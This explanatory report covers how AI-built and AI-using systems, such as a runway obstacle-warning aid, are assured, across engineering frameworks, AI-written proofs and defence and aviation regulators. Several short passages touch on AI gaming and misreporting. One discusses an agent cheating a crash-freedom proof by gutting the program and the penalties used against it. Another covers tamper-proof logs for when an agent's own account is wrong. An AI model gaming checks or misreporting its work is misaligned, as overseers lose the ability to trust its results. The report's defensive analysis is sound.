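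AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. It also notes that an agent with more access can do more harm if it makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. The charity can start by having the agent's tools log every record opened and every email sent, in a place the agent can't alter. Staff could then find out who received a donor's details even if the agent's own account of its work were wrong.

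## What changes when AI does part of the engineering work?

The runway aid's developers could also use AI agents to write the ordinary software around the camera model, the tests for that software, a list of hazards and a first draft of the assurance case. The same AI may then produce both the product and much of the evidence about it.

Suppose a requirement says that the horn must sound when the score reaches 0.50 in two of the last three pictures. An AI agent takes this to mean two pictures in a row, and writes both the software and its tests on that reading. A truck that scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 should set off the horn but doesn't, and every test passes. Human programmers who test their own code make this kind of mistake too, so safety engineers have long wanted someone else to check it. Agents make that harder because they produce more than people can check, and the obvious substitute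 for a human checker is another model.

### A rule for each piece of work

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026), a framework for safety-critical work, divides a project into small units and gives each unit one of six arrangements. If a person instead reviewed everything an AI produced, output that a program can check would get as much human attention as output that needs judgement.

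| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Possible use for the runway aid |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checking: a program tests each AI output against a written specification | Every accepted output meets the specification, if the checker is sound | The design of the camera's mounting bracket |
| Statistically calibrated acceptance: a program accepts outputs that score above a threshold, which engineers set using a sample with known answers | With stated confidence, few accepted outputs break the specification, and the program accepts a useful share | Labels for training pictures |
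| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person made the decision, and the record identifies the AI's advice | The choice of a visibility limit |
| Human acceptance of AI drafts | Nobody releases a draft until an authorised person accepts it | The text of the assurance case |
| Retained conventional tool | An established tool produced the result, within the conditions for which engineers validated it | The stress calculation for the bracket |
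| No AI | No AI output went into the result | The decision to accept the remaining risk |

When a deterministic program checks an AI's work, the guarantee depends on the specification, not on how good the AI is. A worse model only causes more rejections. But a program that checks only a bracket's dimensions will accept a bracket that blocks part of a camera's view.

Statistical acceptance requires recurring work, such as labelling pictures. To show by the 3/n rule that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted labels are wrong, experts have to check about 3,000 accepted labels and find no errors. If the program accepts only 60% of labels, the developers have to start with about 5,000. The result applies to one version of the model and one kind of picture, so they have to repeat the test when either changes.

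The two human arrangements guarantee only that the right person decided. Tan does not claim that the decision is more likely to be correct, which is sensible because reviewers often miss an AI's rare mistakes.

Tan also derives a condition for claiming that AI has improved a recurring task. If people handle the rejected cases as well as before, the gain in the share of correct results is at least

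a × (h − e − s)

Here *a* is the share of outputs the check accepts, *h* is how often the old process would have failed on those cases, *e* is the share of accepted outputs that break the specification, and *s* is the share that meet it but fail the real need. Suppose the check accepts 80% of the labels. Of those, 0.3% break the labelling rules, and 0.4% follow the rules but are still wrong, perhaps because the rules ignore half-hidden trucks. If people mislabel 2% of all pictures, the AI seems to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. But if the accepted pictures are the easy ones, and people mislabel only 0.5% of those, the lower bound on the gain is −0.16 points, and the developers can't claim an improvement.

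### The wing spar

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The analysis had 17 units of work. Deterministic checking covered one unit, conventional tools covered six, human acceptance of drafts covered four, and human judgement with AI advice covered six. None used statistical acceptance or the no-AI arrangement.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry, without access to the checker or an existing reference design. The checker had already given the right answer on 32 trial cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. Claude's design passed all 23 checks on the first attempt, and conventional software then calculated the stresses.

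The highest stress that counted under Tan's rules was 246.5 megapascals in the spar's flange, about 53% of the metal's yield strength of 469 megapascals. Tan had decided in advance to accept a stress figure only if it changed by less than 5% when the software divided the spar into smaller elements, but this one changed by about 26%. The analysis therefore couldn't pass the stress criteria, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling results were stable and passed easily.

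The cause was a gap in the rule. Tan had excluded the region where the spar was clamped, expecting an unreliable stress peak there, but another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load was applied. Tan recorded the gap and did not rewrite the rule to get a pass. The episode is a good reason to set acceptance criteria before anyone sees the results, especially when an agent can try one analysis after another with little effort. It doesn't show that the framework reduces errors, because Tan ran the analysis once, made all the human decisions alone and did not compare the results with those of a manual process.

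### When does an AI tool need qualification?

Aviation already has rules for tools that do engineers' work. In tool qualification, a company shows that a tool is dependable enough for the way engineers rely on it. Under the standard DO-330, the required rigour depends on how much a faulty tool could harm the software's development and on that software's level.

EASA gave a rule of thumb for AI tools in its September paper. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

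If an agent writes the horn software, and engineers verify all of it against the requirements with tests they wrote themselves, the agent may need no qualification. If the agent writes the tests and the engineers treat a pass as evidence, the agent would need qualification, because a bad test could hide a fault. Checking a sample of an agent's output doesn't fully verify it. If an agent labels 10,000 pictures and engineers find no errors in a random 500, up to 60 of the 10,000 labels could still be wrong by the 3/n rule.

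A language model would be very hard to qualify for open-ended work, for the same reasons it is hard to assure in a product. The rule therefore gives companies a strong incentive to check the model's output instead. The rule is difficult to apply when an AI also does the independent verification.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A small conventional program can check some claims about software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). These proofs are about ordinary code, unlike the proofs about neural networks that apply to the camera model.

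In the project described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), each library already had a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds the library random inputs to find crashes. The project's software compiled the library and harness into one program and automatically generated a statement to prove, roughly that no input smaller than 64 megabytes can crash the program. Claude then wrote a proof in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's checker examined every step.

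When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library, and the software generated a new statement for the repaired version. An agent could cheat by changing the program to do nothing, so that it never crashes. The project discouraged this by penalising repairs, giving extra credit for proofs of which inputs a repair affected, and auditing every repair. The work covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

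The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the scale of the work. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 200 working years to read that many lines.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on the author's skill or motives.

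People still have to trust the checker and the mathematical description of the processor and operating system, and that trust can be misplaced. *Keel* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fed about 64 million altered proofs to two checkers for programs that run inside an operating system's core. They found five bugs in the existing checker, while the new one, which its developers had proved sound, never crashed or hung.

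### What the proofs leave out

Engineers also have to check that the proved statement is the one they need. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that opens a file, reads from it and closes it. The reading function wrongly limits each request to the file's total length instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, the function runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof correctly shows that the harness never crashes, but the harness reads only once, and a program that reads twice can still trigger the bug.

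This could be a common problem. In 29 of the libraries, the harnesses called an average of only 22.1% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues used agents to write broader harnesses, which make calls in any permitted order and reach 89.3% of the functions. Ordinary testing with these harnesses revealed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the broader statements, which are harder to prove because they cover call sequences of any length.

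If the runway aid used one of these libraries to unpack its pictures, the developers would therefore have to compare their own calls with those in the harness. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specification and modelling. Tolmach and Klaus's employer sells verification services, but the evidence from Lim and colleagues supports their conclusion. The misread horn requirement could cause the same problem, because if an agent wrote "two pictures in a row" into the specification, even a perfect proof would show only that the software always meets the wrong requirement.

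### Hazard lists, assurance cases and defeaters

No proof checker can confirm that a hazard list is complete, so studies of AI-drafted safety analyses have to compare them with other lists or with expert opinion. Two of these studies concern System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts ask how each control action in a system could cause harm. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) found that models levelled off at about 92% of the items they should have extracted, and that asking more times mainly added wrong entries. Out of 50 items, about four would be missing, and hazards that the source document never mentioned would not count as omissions.

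The choice of model matters too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found that the thoroughness of standard STPA varied more than threefold across models from five vendors. It also reports an analysis in which all 156 potentially unsafe actions had a linked hazard and a safety constraint. That analysis could still be incomplete, because ordinary software had created a slot for every listed combination of controller, action and type of failure, and a controller that nobody listed would have no slot.

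Experts may disagree on what makes a model's answer good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examined 171 defeaters that a model had written for a 2024 study of two assurance cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two safety experts had rated how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. In the cruise control case, they agreed on the ratings for 42 of 75 reasons, slightly fewer than chance would produce.

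Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automatic grader on the ratings the experts shared. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no missed or mistaken labels. This score measures how well the grader reproduces two people's opinions, not whether the defeaters would help anyone find a real flaw, such as the missing pictures of unlit trucks.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) used models to review assurance cases and concluded that they could not yet replace human reviewers. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA examined "whether there was any science behind the buzz". Parasoft, a testing company that promotes AI for drafting assurance cases, acknowledges that their paper cautioned against this use. Models have improved since, and their error rates have probably fallen, but engineers would need a better measure than expert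 ratings to find out by how much.

A flawless draft might also have a drawback. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people write good cases despite the struggle or because of it. The runway aid's developers could discover the beacon problem while drafting the claim about representative pictures, but if an agent drafts the claim fluently, they may simply approve it. Developers could keep the benefit of drafting by writing the main claims themselves and using the agent to look for flaws in them.

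### When one model checks another

A second model can review the first one's work at any hour and in any quantity, but the review's value as evidence depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Using a reviewing model from another vendor therefore does little to ensure that its mistakes will differ from the first model's.

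Suppose an agent misreads the requirement for 1 software module in 100, and a second model misses 1 misreading in 20. If their errors are independent, 1 module in 2,000 is wrong. If 30% of the misreadings come from wording that misleads both models (a common-cause failure), about 1 module in 300 is wrong. The second model still removes two-thirds of the errors, so it is well worth using to find faults, but it provides much less support for a claim that none remain.

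Developers can estimate a checker's catch rate by planting known faults, as Tan did with the altered spar designs. But planted faults may be too easy to catch, because people plant the kinds of mistake they can imagine. A better test uses the first model's own mistakes, found by some means other than a language model, such as a trial on the aircraft.

Checking the work in a different way helps more than having a different brand of model check it. For the horn software, someone who has not seen the code could use the requirement to write down the expected warning for twenty short sequences of scores. The sequence 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 would expose the mistake. A proof checker is also unlikely to miss the same errors as the agent, because it doesn't interpret English, but someone else has to get the specification right.

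### What is left for engineers?

AI can flag possible security flaws faster than people can review them. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at six security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those, or 28%. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The model's reports were worth reading, but its severity ratings were too unreliable to act on without review. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) likewise says that finding flaws is now easy to scale up, and that the bottleneck is verifying, prioritising and repairing them.

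When AI does part of the work, engineers can review the few documents that everything else depends on. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a team that did this for a processor design. Agents wrote most of the proof and could freely change its intermediate steps, because these steps don't affect the final statement. Any change to the agreed design or specification needed a person's approval. After the agents finished one task, the team reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand.

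In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people review a program that generates specifications, then let it produce one for each new task, so their workload stays the same however much the AI agents write. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification in a project that translated material between two proof languages. A mistake in the generator can affect every specification it produces, so engineers should review it much more carefully than any single output.

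This approach works for a processor because engineers can specify what it should do in a few hundred lines. They could write such a specification for the horn software, but not for the camera model. Agents can take over much of the coding and proving around the model, which would give engineers more time for its pictures.

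## How do government and practitioner accounts differ?

Someone other than the people or AI agents who engineer a system usually has to accept it. That person's requirements depend on which account of assurance the project follows. The US Department of Defense relies mainly on tests, EASA on objectives that a developer must meet, and the UK Ministry of Defence on arguments that a responsible official must find convincing.

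Four other organisations offer advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency with no power to regulate AI, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and MITRE advise government departments. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional society, publishes a handbook based on an international standard for the stages of a system's life.

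| Account | Main evidence | Who judges it | Role of people | AI left out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | Tests in realistic military use | The department's own testers | Part of the system under test | Generative AI, reinforcement learning | The department's own organisations |
| EASA, 2024 guidance | Records and test results that meet set objectives | EASA | Users who decide or oversee | The most critical functions, reinforcement learning | Nobody directly, but a product needs EASA's approval |
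| ED-324/ARP6983, draft | Records and test results that meet set objectives | The aviation authority | Left to a separate document | Functions above Level C, models that learn in service | Nobody yet |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Arguments and evidence in proportion to the risk | The official who owns the risk | Accountable and in control | Some everyday tools | The ministry's staff, and suppliers through contracts |
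| NIST | Documented risks, measurements and decisions | The organisation itself | Defined roles and responsibilities | None | Nobody |
| SEI | Checks against users' experience | The project team | Experts who help build and interpret the system | None | Nobody |
| MITRE | Risk evaluations in an assurance plan | The project team and its sponsor | Users who help find the risks | None | Nobody |
| INCOSE | Records of verification and validation | The project and its customer | Elements of the system | None | Nobody, unless a contract cites it |

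These are differences of emphasis. EASA also requires tests, and the Department of Defense also requires plans for managing data, so a developer could use many of the same pictures, counts and test reports under every account. The accounts differ in who can reject that evidence and on what grounds.

### Why the Pentagon tests and EASA sets objectives

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) tells testers to determine whether a system is effective and suitable in military use, whether it would survive and, for a weapon, how lethal it is. The department operates the systems it buys, so it has the crews and test ranges to answer those questions itself.

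It also has reasons not to rely on suppliers or on the armed service that wants the system. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon in 1983 because, according to CBS News, lawmakers thought they lacked a clear and independent view of how weapons performed in real conditions. For the systems it oversees, the office also decides on exceptions to the manual.

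EASA doesn't buy or fly airliners, and manufacturers run most of the tests. EASA's staff have to judge the results, treat competitors alike and justify a refusal. Objectives suit that job because a company knows in advance what it has to show and an inspector can check its records. In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which evidence may need independent assessment. The Pentagon's testers have less need to ask, since they collect much of the evidence themselves. However, objectives can favour process over product, a drawback the FAA raised about the joint standard.

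If the US Air Force bought the runway aid for its transport aircraft, its testers would put military crews in the cockpit and use images the developers had never seen. They would also have to consider whether an enemy could try to fool the camera. For the airliner version, EASA would expect the developers to run the tests and explain why the results are sufficient.

### Britain's risk owners

Buyers don't always rely on tests. The UK Ministry of Defence buys systems too, but its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers projects as different as target recognition and personnel software, and no single test could suit them all. It instead requires confidence in proportion to how much people rely on the system. Risk owners, the officials who answer for a risk, judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life.

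Arguments matter most where direct evidence is weak. Most AI developers build on other companies' software and data, and the ministry's suppliers must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. When engineers can't trace learned behaviour to detailed requirements, suppliers must show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. The ministry keeps its existing safety cases and requires teams to add any risks that AI creates to them.

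Riskier projects need approval from higher up:

| Ethical risk that remains after safeguards | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry that runs the project |

The ministry calculates this rating by assuming that the safeguards work as intended, which is a weakness. One safeguard for the runway aid is a pilot who looks out of the window. If the team assumes that pilots overlook 7% of the obstacles the aid misses, but they actually overlook 41%, the remaining risk will be nearly six times the team's estimate. A more junior official may then approve the project. Approvers should also ask for the rating without the safeguards and for the evidence that each safeguard works.

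JSP 936 also allows a team to argue that the AI carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. This baseline can greatly reduce the testing needed. If crews without the aid overlook about 7% of occupied runways, about 40 trials without a miss would show that the aid does no worse, whereas meeting the limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. The smaller test would be misleading for an aid that is supposed to add to the crew's lookout, because pilots who rely on it may look out less. Such a test probably wouldn't satisfy EASA, which insists that AI must not lower the level of safety people expect of aviation.

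The ministry requires buyers of civil robots and autonomous vehicles to identify the "military delta", the ways military conditions differ from those the product was designed for. The same check would make sense for the runway aid. A military airfield may have trucks under camouflage nets and no lights, conditions that pictures from commercial airports would not show.

The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. A project that can't meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry also recognises that some uses are too hard to assure, and teams must not adopt AI for them.

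An official who is made responsible for a system has a reason to read the evidence, but may also want the system in service. The Nimrod's project team was responsible for the aircraft and also rated its fire hazard "Tolerable". The American arrangement guards against this better because the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is outside the armed services. The British arrangement covers far more systems, including many that would never go to a Pentagon test range.

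### Performance, accountability and authority

The Department of Defense tests people and machines together. Its manual calls for measuring workload and response time, and for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how a project divides functions between people and AI, partly to show that there is no "accountability gap". EASA, which has to decide what evidence to demand before a product enters service, sorts systems by how much authority the AI has.

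American defence testers want to know whether the crew and the machine can do the job. British defence officials also have to assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that somebody is responsible for the outcome. A captain who is fully accountable for a landing can still overlook a truck, so an air force would need both the performance test and the analysis of responsibility.

The draft aviation standard leaves out human factors and information security. EUROCAE lists separate reports on these topics, with the same target date as the standard. The reports are assessments of concerns, so developers may still have to look elsewhere for requirements.

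### What does it mean to leave a kind of AI out?

Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover generative AI or reinforcement learning. The US military can still use them, but testers must rely on the department's general test rules. The department has also left generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions of its guidebook for developmental testers.

The department is already using AI, before the procedures are ready. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the department's approach to responsible AI in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February. The examples GAO examined included AI agents and automatic target recognition.

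An exclusion has more force in aviation because an airline can't fly a product that the authority won't approve. In 2024, EASA initially barred learned components from the two strictest assurance levels, which rules out a camera that controls landings by itself. The US department can accept an immature technology if it thinks the military benefit is worth the risk, but EASA has to protect passengers who never agreed to take that kind of risk.

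JSP 936 defines its scope by how a technology is used. It covers language models in personnel software and reinforcement learning in command systems, but excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools when the risk is low. This is sensible for a large organisation, because the same language model can draft a lunch invitation or summarise intelligence. But bringing a technology into scope doesn't provide a way to test it. A British team with a language model has duties that an American team doesn't have under Manual 5000.101, though both face much the same technical difficulty in testing the model.

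### Which texts are in force?

In early December 2026, several of the aviation texts are still proposals:

| Text | Status | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | In force since 9 December 2024 | An update when test methods for the excluded kinds of AI mature |
| US guidebook for developmental testers | Guidance, February 2025 | Later editions on generative AI and reinforcement learning |
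| JSP 936 Part 1 | In force, November 2024 | A review at least every two years |
| EASA's guidance on Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | A final version of the June 2026 draft |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal, November 2025 | EASA's replies to comments, then a second proposal |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Publication, with a target of 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Duties that start in stages |
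| NIST framework | Voluntary, January 2023 | No fixed deadline for users |

EASA's November 2025 proposal would turn part of its guidance into formal specifications covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA's specifications normally describe an accepted way to meet the law, and an applicant may propose another. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

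The June 2026 paper extends the guidance beyond the proposed rules to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and the advanced automation of Level 3. EASA took comments until 12 August and described the paper as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. A developer of a Level 3 system can use the draft to see what EASA is likely to ask, but can't treat it as a settled route to approval.

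EUROCAE opened the draft of the joint standard for comment on 1 August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the publication target, which has since slipped by six months. EUROCAE also plans a study, due in June 2027, of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning. Developers of reinforcement learning systems will therefore have to agree on a method with the authority case by case for some time.

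The dates when the EU AI Act's high-risk duties take effect have also been under revision. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval under certain EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Anyone planning around them will need to check the current text of the Act.

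Neither date is decisive for the runway aid, because the Act applies to aviation mainly through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation law. The amendment requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so the aid's developers will meet those requirements through EASA's specifications. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so an air force's version of the aid would not have to comply.

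### Advice without a pass mark

NIST's framework groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities, describes the system and its setting, measures the risks, and then decides what to do about them. NIST deliberately doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Two airlines could both follow the framework even if one accepted 1 missed runway in 100 and the other accepted only 1 in 10,000.

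NIST wrote the framework for banks, hospitals and software companies as well as aircraft makers. No single limit could suit them all, and NIST has no inspectors to enforce one. Leaving out a limit would be a serious omission in an approval standard, but the framework is most useful for making sure that somebody in the organisation sets one and records the reasons.

The practitioner accounts reflect their writers' work. SEI's practices, such as those on staffing and data budgets, help a manager run a project. MITRE's assurance plan helps a team find and track risks, including risks that come from the design rather than the model. INCOSE's handbook treats the camera, the model, the horn and the pilots as parts of one system. The system's makers must trace each requirement to a real need and check that they have met it. These organisations don't approve products, so they don't need to specify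 exactly how much evidence is enough.

Advice can still become binding if a buyer writes it into a contract, but the buyer then has to turn it into something both sides can check. A clause such as "Follow the NIST framework" would be hard to enforce, but a supplier could clearly pass or fail a required test on 30,000 unseen occupied runways.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

A test-led approach also needs enough testers. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found work that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He estimated that the changes would save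 $300 million a year.

Breaking Defense reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 at the start, falling to 30 in June 2025 and rising to 45 in January 2026. On either count, the office lost roughly two-thirds of its posts or more.

The list of programmes it oversees also shrank, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Employees told GAO that the department had cancelled or merged some of the programmes that left the list, and that officials had decided others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from two or three to nearly six, then fell to about four.

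GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But staff who assess individual programmes said they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the loss of senior civilians affected how the armed services viewed the reorganised office's relevance to testing decisions.

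Fast-track programmes may receive especially little scrutiny. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one accelerated route in February 2026. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to expand that oversight. Some staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

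GAO's figures are good evidence that the office can examine fewer systems, and in less depth. The claim that more faults will reach troops rests on the judgement of staff whose office had been cut. GAO did not count such faults or report separately on AI-enabled systems. The cuts may affect these systems more than most, because a retrained model needs new tests and testers have to keep adding to the data they withhold from developers.

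The department's policies also lag behind its advice. Its non-binding guidebook for developmental testers recommends involving them early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the department's binding policies with the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It planned to revise its department-wide test policies by the end of 2026.

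### Responsible-AI staff in the United States and Britain

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads its work on responsible AI, the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's October report, says the department's responsible-AI coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

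The gap had practical effects. Joint Staff officials told GAO they had trouble coordinating work under the department's 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out what other parts of the department were doing. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and address its staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations.

The department's priorities have also changed. Its January 2026 AI strategy emphasises speed and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. According to GAO, the strategy also specifies that responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Faster adoption leaves a small staff with less time to review each system, though it isn't necessarily less safe.

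Britain appears to have done better. Each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, as JSP 936 requires, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence.

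The comparison is less favourable to Britain than it looks. An organisation can appoint a senior officer by adding a duty to an existing job, whereas the Pentagon was trying to fill ten specialist posts. American officials also told GAO that one of the first tasks they completed was choosing or hiring responsible-AI leads in each part of the department. The British account comes from the ministry's own report, while an outside auditor found the American shortfalls. Readers cannot tell from the appointments or the vacancies how well anyone examined a particular system.

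### Britain's plan for private assessors

The British government hopes that private companies will do much of the checking of AI systems in the civilian economy. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* in September 2025. Under this plan, a developer or buyer would pay an independent firm to assess an AI system, much as companies pay auditors to examine their accounts.

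The department identified several obstacles, including the uneven quality of assessments, a shortage of skills and assessors' limited access to the systems they examine. It proposed a group of professional bodies and other organisations that would write a voluntary code of ethics and work towards certifying assessors. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Certifying people is a cautious first step, because assessors don't yet have agreed standards for much of their work.

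A market could supply more reviewers than a regulator can employ, and specialist firms could learn from many clients. But the client pays the assessor and may prefer one who finds few problems. Specialists can also sign off work without reading the reports, as the Nimrod's adviser did. A buyer should therefore ask what an assessor examined as well as what qualifications they hold.
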